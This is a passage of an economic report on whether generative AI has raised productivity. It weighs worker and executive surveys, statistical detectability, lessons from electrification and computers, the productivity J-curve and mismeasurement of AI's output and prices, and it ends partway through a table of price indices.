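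*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, summarises work by Charles Jones, who argues that bottlenecks, or "weak links", can prevent the acceleration in growth that people might expect from automation. The paper also describes an economic model in which growth accelerates without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In the formula, s eventually matters more than k. An AI model that can also obtain the missing doctor's letter would help the insurer more than one that reads the letter faster.

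### How much work people do with AI

These projections are for ten years ahead, and most assume far wider use than exists today. Surveys of workers give a better idea of the effect to expect by now.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, a St. Louis Fed article, that workers who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their hours in the previous week. Averaged over the whole workforce, that implied a productivity gain of about 1.1%. They also reported that AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of all US work hours in November 2024, when the data were collected. Multiplying the 1.1% gain by labour's share of income gives a TFP gain of roughly 0.7%. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the time savings workers reported therefore implied about as large a TFP gain as Acemoglu expected over ten years.

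Workers may be overestimating the time they save, since few people know how long a task would have taken without help. Saving time also does not always increase output. Someone who finishes a report an hour early and goes home has gained an hour of free time, but the employer's output has not changed.

Use has grown since then. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, cites the same team's estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog shows that the share of hours in which people use AI and the share of time they save have both risen steadily. Poleg reports that by the second quarter of 2026 nearly four in ten employed adults had used AI for work in the previous week, and describes the hours used and saved as still small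 and rising slowly. If the time saved grew in proportion to the number of users, the 1.1% would have become about 1.5% by the end of 2025, or half a percentage point a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release.

For most tasks, only a minority of workers use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that at least a fifth of workers use AI in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks. A summary published by Equitable Growth adds that at least half of workers use it for under 3% of tasks. The paper also found that exposure scores of the kind Acemoglu used for his first factor explain only about half of the variation in which workers use AI. Workers often have not tried a model on tasks that it could in theory speed up.

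### What executives report

The survey of nearly 6,000 executives that Yicai described is the most careful attempt to ask firms directly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, in which executives in all four countries answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia ran it through panels they already had, which made it easier to recruit real executives.

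| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| Executives' own use (hours a week) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Executives reporting no effect on productivity, past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Expected productivity gain, next three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Text generation with language models was the most common use of AI, at 41% of firms, but a firm also counted as using AI if it used robotics or machine learning for data processing. More than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment. Most of those who reported an effect on productivity said it was positive, and the researchers estimate an average gain of 0.29% over three years.

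Executives chose from ranges, so the averages are approximate. The researchers counted "up to 1 hour" of weekly use as half an hour, "1 to 5 hours" as three, and anything above five as seven and a half. The 7% of executives in the top group account for over a third of the average. For productivity, the choices were no effect, a change of less than 5% either way, or a change of more than 5%.

Suppose everyone in a firm uses AI for 1.5 hours a week to do work that would take two hours without it. Each person saves half an hour in a 40-hour week, a gain of 1.25%. The survey asked about sales per employee, which can easily change by several per cent in a year when a large customer leaves or prices rise. Few managers would notice a 1.25% gain spread over three years, and fewer still would attribute it to AI, so most would truthfully tick "no effect".

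Suppose that AI saves 80% of the time, as in Anthropic's first estimate. The 1.5 hours of use would then replace 7.5 hours of work, saving six hours a week, or 15% of a 40-hour week, and managers would notice that. So the survey is real evidence that at least one of three assumptions is wrong: that AI saves 80% of the time, that everyone uses it for 1.5 hours a week, and that the saved time turns into sales. It is weak evidence against any one of them, because staff might use AI less than that, spend the savings on checking, or do more work that customers don't pay for.

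The calculation uses the executives' own hours, which are a poor proxy for use across their firms. Yotzov and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that executives can tell their staff to use AI. But a finance director spends much of the week in meetings, while a programmer may work with AI all day, and software that sorts invoices automatically takes up nobody's hours. The researchers also surveyed about 3,000 US employees, who used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week. That makes the example reasonable for typical staff, but we can't infer much from an average about the firms that use AI most.

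Executives expect AI to have a much larger effect over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. US employees expect a smaller productivity gain, 0.9%, and think employment at their firms will rise. Yotzov and colleagues point out that the executives' past forecasts of sales and employment were fairly accurate, but forecasting total sales is different from estimating how much of a change AI will cause. Even the executives' forecast is too small to test easily, since 1.4% over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, and 60% of executives still expect no effect.

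### "Zero financial payoff"

In October 2026 Slok went further than he had in February, writing in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his evidence: profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, shows no lift either.

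Margins at the 493 companies are close to 10%, according to Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies*. Suppose wages make up 30% of their revenue and AI saves 1.25% of working time, as in the example above. If the companies cut their wage bills by the same percentage and kept all the savings, their margins would rise from about 10% to 10.4%. Spending 0.2% of revenue on AI would halve that gain, and passing savings on to customers would shrink it further. A change in interest rates or fuel prices could easily hide what remained.

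A 15% saving in working time could raise margins by 4.5 points, so flat margins would be surprising unless competition had forced prices down. In that case, revenue per worker is the better test, because it is adjusted for inflation and should rise if fewer people produce the same goods. Flat revenue per worker therefore suggests that large companies outside technology have not made savings on that scale. But it cannot distinguish a saving of 1% from none, so "zero" is more precise than the data allow.

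Slok's own explanation is more about how companies use AI than what it can do. He says that mainstream companies have begun to treat AI as a cost to be trimmed, and that its economic effects will stay very limited while spending on it is confined to a small part of the economy. If so, the 493 companies would look much the same even with far better models. His one claim about capability is that AI may be "a great calculator" but business intelligence is mostly judgment. The margins don't test that claim. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, was looking at much the same economy that week and still expected AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits.

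### What national statistics could detect

Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. By Brynjolfsson's estimate, which Fortune (2026) reported, US productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. For a rough calculation, assume that ordinary influences give annual growth a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, that they are independent from year to year, and that economists know exactly what growth would have been without AI. If AI adds d points a year, the number of years of data needed to detect it is

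n = (2.8 / d)²

The 2.8 comes from the usual standards for a statistical test: an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table applies the formula to the estimates above and to three others. Yotzov and colleagues cite two of these, a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast and a study of Europe by Misch and co-authors at the International Monetary Fund. The third is a forecast by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which Hazan (2026) describes in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*.

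| Estimate | Extra growth (points a year) | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Over 1,000 |
| Misch and co-authors, Europe | 0.2 | About 200 |
| US workers' reported time savings | 0.5 | 31 |
| Anthropic, after allowing for failures | 0.9 | 10 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.8–1.3 | 5–12 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Anthropic's first estimate; Merali | 1.8 | 2–3 |

Some rows refer to TFP and others to labour productivity, which makes little difference at this level of precision. The waits are also underestimates, because nobody knows what growth would have been without AI, and the larger forecasts are averages over a decade in which use starts low. Even a sustained rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% would take 16 years to detect. Writing for EIG (2026), a research group in Washington, the economist Chad Syverson calls such a rise substantial, since it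 would leave GDP per person 7% higher after a decade.

Revisions to the data add error. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that statisticians lowered their figure for US job growth by about 403,000. That is about 0.25% of all jobs, so if output were unchanged, measured productivity would rise by the same percentage. A single routine correction can be half as large as the effect that workers' reported savings would have on productivity in a year.

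A null result is strong evidence against capable models if, given how much people actually used AI, capable models would have moved the figure by about three times its standard error. With four years of data since ChatGPT's release, the standard error of average growth is half a percentage point, so the expected effect would have to be about 1.5 points a year. If the expected effect is only half a point, perfectly flat data have a likelihood ratio of 0.61 for capable models against no effect, and someone who began at even odds should still put the chance of capable models at 38%. If the expected effect is 1.5 points, the ratio is 0.01 and the chance falls to about 1%.

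Critics and enthusiasts both tend to skip the phrase "as much as people actually used them" in the rule. Goldman's 1.5 points assumed widespread adoption, so four flat years would refute only the idea that capable models had already spread through the economy and paid off. Surveys of use had already shown that they had not spread that far.

Comparing industries can reveal smaller effects, because a recession or a change in interest rates hits many industries at once and partly cancels out in the comparison. Hatzius reports a statistically significant correlation between AI use and slower employment growth across US industries outside manufacturing. This correlation is about jobs rather than productivity, though, and the industries that adopted AI fastest may have had other reasons to hire less.

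## Allowing for delay and complementary investment

The estimates above multiply the hours in which people use AI by the time it saves them, which assumes that every saving becomes output at once. But a firm may have to reorganize its work, and pay for doing so, before it gains much from a technology. A weak result can therefore mean that a capable technology has not raised output yet, or that the technology never will. Always answering "not yet" is the cop-out that Solow complained about, so delay is a useful explanation only if it predicts something that people can check.

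### How factories electrified

The usual example of a long delay is the electric motor, which Paul David chose. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) provides much of the engineering detail, drawing on reports by engineers and factory owners of the time.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running. If a shaft or the engine broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

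Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms.

During the 1890s some owners moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Each group could start and stop on its own, and architects could add wings and separate workshops that belts could hardly have reached. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But energy accounted for only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the direct saving was less than 1% of costs.

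With unit drive, every machine had its own motor. This usually cost more to install, because the separate motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the whole group. But with no shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building and move one machine without stopping the others. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so owners could build lighter, single-storey factories, and materials moved through them faster and more reliably.

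Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in US factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and 78% in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) compares this with total factor productivity in manufacturing, which grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

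David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity from large power stations also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants.

People who visited factories that used unit drive knew much earlier what it could do. In 1901 Columbia University professor F. B. Crocker told fellow engineers that manufacturers often got 20% or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and his examples came from firms that had chosen to electrify, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Even so, his reports were better evidence of what motors could do than the national statistics, which showed little effect for nearly two more decades.

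Motors can't explain the whole productivity surge of the 1920s. If every electrified factory had switched to unit drive in that decade and gained 30%, manufacturing TFP would have risen by about 24%, but it rose by 76%. Later layouts may have raised productivity more than those of 1901 did. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe. Industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before, and employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer.

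Some of the delay was in the technology itself. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower, and no factory owner could have run a large plant on them. Counting from 1883 therefore exaggerates how slow the users were.

### Computers and reorganised work

Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found something similar in a 2002 study of about 300 large American firms. Computers were more productive in firms that also relied on teams, let front-line staff make more decisions and employed better-educated workers.

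A year later Brynjolfsson and Hitt published a study of 527 large firms covering 1987 to 1994, when computers seemed to be doing nothing for national productivity. Over one-year intervals, firms that added computers gained about enough output to cover the computers' cost. Over intervals of five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large.

Their explanation is that firms spent the years in between reorganising, an investment missing from the data. The larger figure is therefore the return on computers and reorganisation together, and crediting it all to computers would overstate their contribution. Errors in the computer data could also produce some of this pattern, because they distort one-year changes more than seven-year ones. But the result still makes the idea of a delay more specific, since we can use it to predict which firms should gain and roughly when.

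### The productivity J-curve

When an insurer's staff spend a month redesigning how they handle claims, statisticians count their hours as an input but not the new procedure as an output. The procedure is intangible capital, and it will help the insurer for years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how this omission affects measured productivity.

Let Y be measured output, I the intangible capital that firms build in a year, and U the stock of intangible capital they already have. Firms produce both kinds of output from ordinary capital K, labour L and intangible capital U, with efficiency A:

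Y + I = A × F(K, L, U)

Write g for a growth rate and s for a share of measured output. If each input earns what it adds to output, then

g(Y) = g(A) + s(K)g(K) + s(L)g(L) + s(U)g(U) − s(I)g(I)

Statisticians can see Y, K and L, so they calculate TFP growth by subtracting the K and L terms from g(Y). This leaves an error:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = s(U)g(U) − s(I)g(I)

Strictly, g(A) is true TFP growth scaled up by (Y + I)/Y, but the difference is small when I is small. The term with I is the output firms give up to build intangible capital, and the term with U is the output they later get from it. Early on, firms have little intangible capital and are quickly building more, so measured growth is too low. Later they build less but benefit from what they have, so measured growth is too high.

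Suppose the insurer can settle 100 units of claims a year with fixed staff and equipment. It then redesigns its work around an AI model. Each unit of redesign work reduces that year's settled claims by one unit and adds 0.2 units of output in every later year.

| Year | Redesign work | Claims settled | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 98.0 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 96.4 | −1.6% |
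| 3 | 4 | 97.2 | +0.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 100.0 | +2.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 102.4 | +2.4% |
| 6 | 0 | 102.4 | 0.0% |

In year 2, for example, the insurer has 2 more units of intangible capital than in year 1, which add 0.4 units of output. But it also does 2 more units of redesign work, so measured output falls by 1.6 units.

True TFP growth is zero in every year, because all the extra output comes from capital that the insurer paid for. But the accounts show productivity down 3.6% after year 2, and someone who looked then might conclude that the AI didn't work. The rise of over 5% in years 4 and 5 might suggest that the models had suddenly improved, although the insurer used the same model throughout. Brynjolfsson argued in 2026 that AI's gains had begun to appear in the US figures. Even if he is right, part of the rise would be the return on earlier unrecorded work.

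Measured growth turns positive in year 3, when redesign work is at its peak but no longer growing. A J-curve can therefore hide gains for a long time only if the unrecorded investment keeps rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure after adjusting for intangible capital related to computer hardware and software. Software accounted for more of the gap than hardware. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. Together, these estimates imply that the official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. That is about a quarter of the slowdown in labour productivity growth after 2004, so most of the slowdown needs another explanation.

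Nobody can observe intangible capital directly, so one method estimates it from share prices. If investors value firms with a lot of software at much more than the software cost, the method counts the excess as intangible capital. When investors are too optimistic, it counts their optimism as capital too. Using this method on AI during a stock-market boom could therefore show a large hidden investment that firms had never made.

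Syverson (2022) gives a version of the formula that needs fewer data, because it assumes that intangible capital grows as fast as ordinary capital:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (g(I) − g(K))

Here η is intangible investment's share of total output, including unmeasured output. Suppose η is 2%, intangible investment grows 30% a year, ordinary capital grows 3%, and measured TFP growth is 1%. True TFP growth is then about 1.5%, but it falls to about 0.9% if intangible investment stops growing. Measured growth is thus much too low for a fairly short time, then slightly too high for a period that can last decades.

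These formulas also limit how much missing growth hidden investment can explain. To hide one percentage point of annual growth, unrecorded investment has to rise by about 1% of output every year, and by more once it starts to earn a return. After three years it would be at least 3% of output, equivalent to every worker in the country spending more than an hour of a 40-hour week reorganising work for AI. US employees in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for only 1.8 hours a week in total. Chips and data centres aren't part of this hidden investment, because statisticians already count them. Hidden investment could plausibly conceal a few tenths of a point at present, but hardly the 1.8 points in Anthropic's first estimate.

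### Industrial AI in American factories

Some of the best evidence that AI itself has a J-curve comes from factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a compulsory survey in which the US Census Bureau asked plant managers about AI in 2021, before ChatGPT. Industrial AI includes cameras that learn to spot defects and software that learns to predict when a machine will need repair. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), reports that the sample had about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8% used AI.

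The researchers scored each plant on how widely it used AI. Plants with higher scores produced more, but they also tended to be larger and better equipped. Once the researchers controlled for size, industry, equipment, management and other software, a plant one standard deviation higher on the AI score had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. They also tracked about 55,000 manufacturing firms, assuming that none used AI in 2012. Firms that had adopted more AI by 2017 were around 2% less productive than they had been earlier.

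Another estimate is much larger, a loss of 44%. It relies on managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was holding them back, and assumes that those answers are related to productivity only through the use of AI. The estimate applies to the roughly 3% of plants that adopted AI only because they had the expertise, and McElheran and colleagues warn that it does not describe a typical adopter. Their checks support the assumption about managers' answers, but nobody can test it directly. The smaller losses are more believable, because a manager's view of the plant's AI skills might easily reflect how well the plant is run.

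Plants that used more AI showed physical signs of reorganisation. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. The older ones also dropped some established routines, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers, which could account for about half of their productivity loss. These findings depend on the same assumption as the 44%, so their direction is more trustworthy than their size. They suggest that much of the loss was real disruption, whereas the apparent loss in the insurer example came entirely from leaving an investment out of the accounts.

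The gains came later and went mostly to younger firms. Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had grown faster in employment, sales and labour productivity than other surviving firms. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% more labour productivity growth over those four years. The early losses fell largely on older firms, while the youngest adopters seem to have gained from the start.

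This contrast between young and old firms is the most useful result for judging capability. If the systems had been unable to do the work, they should have disappointed young firms too. Young firms had fewer established routines to disrupt, though they may also have chosen easier uses.

The evidence for a full J-curve is weaker. McElheran and colleagues do not know the year in which each firm adopted AI, so they could not follow firms through a loss and a recovery. The growth figures also don't prove that the average adopter gained overall, since a firm that loses 2% and then grows an extra 2% is roughly back where it started. The later results also include only firms that survived.

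### What a delay has to predict

Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt raised the main objection in 1997, when economists were still waiting for computers to raise productivity. Even if information technology would increase TFP growth in the long run, they said, the long run was an "uncomfortably vague" time-scale. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, quotes them but maintains that such transitions typically take decades. He adds that nothing guarantees a good result. Both claims may well be true, but together they allow decades of flat productivity followed by either success or failure, so hardly any figure could contradict them.

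Setting a deadline for the payoff lets flat years count as some evidence against capable AI, even after allowing for delay. Suppose that if AI is capable, a visible payoff is equally likely to begin at any time in the next T years, and that if it isn't, none ever will. After t flat years, the likelihood ratio of capable to not capable is 1 − t/T. With a deadline of ten years, four flat years give a ratio of 0.6, and someone who started at even odds should now put the chance that AI is capable at 38%. With a deadline of 40 years, the ratio is 0.9 and the chance is 47%. With no deadline, the ratio stays at 1, so the person learns nothing from the flat years.

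If firms are reorganising around AI, the money and staff time they spend on it should be detectable before any productivity gains appear. For generative AI, the evidence is mixed. Peck (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI's anti-change agents* that most companies had bought AI tools without working out what to do next. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill that nobody could justify. Brian Elliott, an adviser at the consulting firm Charter, said that individuals were reporting gains while their companies saw hardly any, and that AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. Rob Hornby of the consultancy AlixPartners described an influx of clients who wanted help. Consultants have an interest in saying that companies need to transform, but the executives at a private dinner Peck attended also thought that whole workflows might need a redesign.

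If most companies have not begun to reorganise, their flat results can't be the early part of a J-curve, which requires large and growing investment. The simpler explanation is that they aren't using AI in a way that would make much difference. Heavy investment in reorganisation or a slow start could each explain a firm's flat results even if AI is capable, but both can't be true of the same firm in the same year. Slok's report that companies outside technology are trimming their AI spending also counts against a large hidden investment by those companies.

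Spending is weak evidence because it shows only what managers expect, and managers also spend heavily on projects that fail. Returns that grow with time since adoption are better evidence, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt found this pattern for computers. The pattern is harder to interpret for AI because the models improve every year. A firm that adopted in 2023 might do better in 2026 only because it now has a better model. Researchers can address this by comparing early and late adopters in the same year, when both can use the same models. If firms need time to adjust, the early adopters should be ahead. If both groups do equally well, the improvement probably came from the models.

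Such a comparison has to include firms that closed. Suppose AI has no effect on average, and four adopters' productivity changes by −6%, −2%, +2% and +6%. If the worst performer closes, the other three average a 2% gain. Closures among firms without AI would partly offset this bias, but the J-curve predicts a deep initial loss for adopters, which would make them more likely to close.

Looking at new firms is the quickest way to check whether slow adjustment explains missing productivity gains. They have no old layout to replace, so they should benefit early from a technology whose only problem is slow adjustment. Young manufacturers seem to have done so with industrial AI. For generative AI, software development looks the most promising so far. Peck writes that there is little question that AI has changed how software engineers work, but that is not yet a measured gain in output. If companies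 that designed their work around AI from the beginning still produced no more per worker than their older rivals, missing capability or reliability would become a likelier explanation than slow reorganisation.

Even clear evidence of a delay doesn't show what people were waiting for. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022. They measured each company's AI resources from its staff, assets and public statements, and used patents to measure how far inventors had combined AI with the technologies of the company's field. AI resources raised productivity more in fields where inventors had combined the two further. The difference came mainly from progress in the field as a whole, much less from companies moving into better-prepared fields.

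Zeng and colleagues give early attempts to find drugs with AI as an example. Biomedical data were scattered, simulation models were crude, and the AI's predictions often failed to carry over to usable compounds. A drug company could have reorganised perfectly and still gained little. Zeng and colleagues count both better data and better methods as complements to AI. This report treats missing data as a missing complement, because capability assumes suitable tools and information, but it treats a method that fails even with good data as a gap in capability. Researchers can't use patents to distinguish between the two. Anyone who explains a weak result by delay should therefore say whether firms were waiting for their own managers to reorganise, for data or for a better model.

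### Whether AI should pay off sooner

Electrification needed power stations, wiring and new buildings, and existing factory buildings could last for decades. Most people can use a new AI model through a web browser on the day its developer releases it. Electric motors took about 26 years to reach a quarter of the power capacity in US factories, whereas 41% of American workers were using generative AI three years after ChatGPT's release. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures a share of total capacity and the second counts workers as users however little they use AI. Still, getting the technology to its users is clearly no longer the slow part.

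AI can also help with its own installation by writing the code that connects two databases, converting old records and drafting training material. How much time this saves depends on what else the firm has to do. Suppose the insurer's changeover would take ten years, four for software and data and six for dealing with regulators, negotiating new contracts and reaching agreement among staff. If AI does the software and data work five times faster, the changeover still takes 6.8 years.

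Many of the remaining obstacles are of that second kind. Hornby told Peck that companies that fear liability for an AI agent's mistakes are "just stopping the activity". Banks, for example, worry about an agent using a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic named "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. A more reliable model might ease the worry about liability, but it would not settle who pays when something goes wrong.

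Rapid progress can even lengthen the delay. The insurer's redesign required 12 units of work and returned 2.4 a year, so it took five years to break even. If managers expect a new model to make the redesign obsolete after three years, they should wait. Factory owners who had installed group drive faced a similar choice when unit drive became available, and many kept group drive.

The delay should therefore vary a lot between kinds of work. It should be short for a small software company that can change its methods in a week, and long for a hospital or a bank. Anyone who expects AI to install itself quickly everywhere should also treat flat years as stronger evidence against capable models. Four flat years are moderate evidence on a ten-year deadline, but on a five-year deadline the likelihood ratio falls to 0.2.

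Delay also affects which models the evidence is about. If firms typically need three years to turn a model into output, productivity figures for late 2026 mostly reflect what people could do with the models of 2023. A flat figure would then count against those older models but be little evidence about the ones on sale now. This defence of the latest models is fair only if the person making it will judge them by the figures for 2029.

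## Checking whether the statistics miss the output

People may already enjoy gains from AI that statisticians have failed to count, as Brynjolfsson suspected of computers in 1993. This explanation is easier to test than the idea that the gains are still to come, because economists can estimate how much output a measurement error could hide and compare that with the amount supposedly missing.

### How an error in a price index hides output

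Statisticians rarely count an economy's output directly. They add up what buyers spent and remove the effect of price changes:

Δln(real output) = Δln(spending) − Δln(price index)

Suppose spending on translation software rises 5% in a year and its price index rises 2%. Statisticians record about 3% more output. But if the software improved enough that the price of a translation of the same quality fell 3%, output grew about 8%. Measured price growth was 5 points too high, so measured output growth was 5 points too low. If households spend 1% of GDP on this software, the error lowers measured GDP growth by 0.05 points.

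This error is likely for fast-improving products because statisticians usually compare prices with a matched-model index, which follows each product's price from month to month. When a better product arrives at the old one's price, buyers get more for their money, but no single product has become cheaper, so the index stays flat. A hedonic index instead estimates how prices depend on characteristics such as speed and memory, then tracks the price of a fixed set of characteristics. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models without hedonic adjustment for the software in its consumer price index.

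Entirely new products are even harder to measure. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the US consumer price index about ten years after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by around 80%, and the index never recorded that fall.

Some output goes uncounted because nobody sells it. Someone who prepares a tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300 lowers GDP by $300, although the return still gets done. Statisticians also infer much of the government's output from what it pays for staff and other inputs. If a benefits office used AI to process twice as many applications with the same staff, its recorded output might not change. Hospitals and law firms sell their services, but their output is much harder to define than a car factory's, as Sytsma notes.

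Measurement errors can also make AI look better than it is. If a company replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot that customers like less but keeps its prices the same, statisticians may record the same output from fewer workers.

Businesses buy much of their AI to make other things, which limits how much an error in the price of AI affects GDP. GDP includes the policies an insurer sells but not the AI services it buys to process claims. If statisticians underestimate how good those services are, the AI company looks less productive and the insurer more productive, but GDP stays the same. Any extra policies or claims the insurer handles count as its output, whatever price index statisticians use for AI.

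### Tests on the slowdown after 2004

US labour productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2015, just as smartphones and social media were spreading. Many people suspected that statisticians were missing the value of these products. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that they would have to be missing about $2.7 trillion of output in 2015, or $8,400 per person. That is how much higher GDP would have been if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. The journal version, Syverson (2017), raised the total to at least $3 trillion.

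Syverson then asked whether digital goods could plausibly have supplied that much. Most of them need an internet connection, so the value of free services should show up in the consumer surplus from internet access, which is the amount people would be willing to pay for it beyond its actual price. Most of the estimates he reviewed came to less than $150 billion a year. The largest, $842 billion, also counted the time people spent online, which Syverson valued generously, but it was still less than a third of the missing output.

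He also looked at the industries that make computers, software, telecommunications and media. Their prices would have had to fall 9.3% a year, instead of the measured 1.4%, to account for the whole $2.7 trillion. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries he examined, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how many households had broadband or how large the digital industries were.

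His last test compared national income with national product, which should be equal. If companies were paying workers to make things that they then gave away, recorded income should exceed recorded product. It did, but the gap had opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and came from profits rather than wages.

Syverson considered none of these tests decisive on its own. The cross-country comparison is fairly weak, since it covers only about two dozen countries with the necessary data. The comparison with consumer surplus is more convincing, because even generous assumptions left most of the gap unexplained.

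In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) corrected the growth figures for the years both before and after 2004. They needed both periods because measurement error can explain the slowdown only if the error grew. If statisticians had missed half a percentage point of growth every year in both periods, the true slowdown would be as large as the measured one.

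They found large errors in the prices of computers and communications equipment, and these errors had become somewhat worse since 2004. But the United States made much more of this equipment itself before 2004, so correcting the prices added more to growth in that earlier period. On balance, the corrections made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger. Productivity growth also slowed sharply in retail, wholesale and manufacturing, where output is relatively easy to measure.

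Byrne and colleagues agreed that Facebook and Google benefited people enormously, but did not think most of this benefit belonged in business output. Someone who spends an evening on Facebook uses a free service and their own time to produce something they enjoy, much as they would by playing football with their children. This can improve their life without making any business more productive.

### What free services are worth

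Economists who study consumer surplus reply that people care about these benefits, so somebody should measure them. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) propose a companion to GDP that includes them. They run experiments to find out how much money people will accept to give up a service for a month. They estimate that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth.

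That is a lot for one free website, but it would take between 14 and 30 services contributing as much as Facebook to explain a slowdown of 1.5 points. The researchers also valued other goods, including smartphone cameras, WhatsApp and digital maps. But every good produces some consumer surplus, as the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) points out. If people take up Instagram and watch less television, counting all of Instagram's value without subtracting the lost value of television overstates the gain.

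Collis and Brynjolfsson used the same approach in 2025 to estimate that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. That is about 0.3% of GDP, built up over the two years after ChatGPT's release, so counting it in GDP would have raised annual growth by less than 0.2 percentage points. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* describes newer surveys of 1,500 to 2,000 people each, running to July 2026. The samples match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, but the participants come from an online survey platform and may well use AI more than other people.

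These estimates are also modest evidence about capability, since people would not demand money to give up a chatbot that did nothing for them. But they may value it for company or entertainment, which is little evidence about whether it could do an accountant's job.

### The falling price of a benchmark score

AI has improved faster than computers or smartphones did, so the error in its measured price could be much larger. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 1/725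 of the cost.

A company could therefore keep its AI budget flat and buy 13 times as many answers of the same quality a year later. Someone who looked only at spending would see no change.

Zhu built something closer to an official price index, using the listed prices of all models on sale instead of only the cheapest. From January 2025 to July 2026, a matched-model index of price per token fell 7% a year. Zhu's main hedonic index, which uses benchmark scores to measure quality, fell about 40%. Nearly all the improvement came through new models, and a matched-model index leaves out a model until its second month on sale.

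| Estimate | Quality held constant by | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Following each model separately | 7% |
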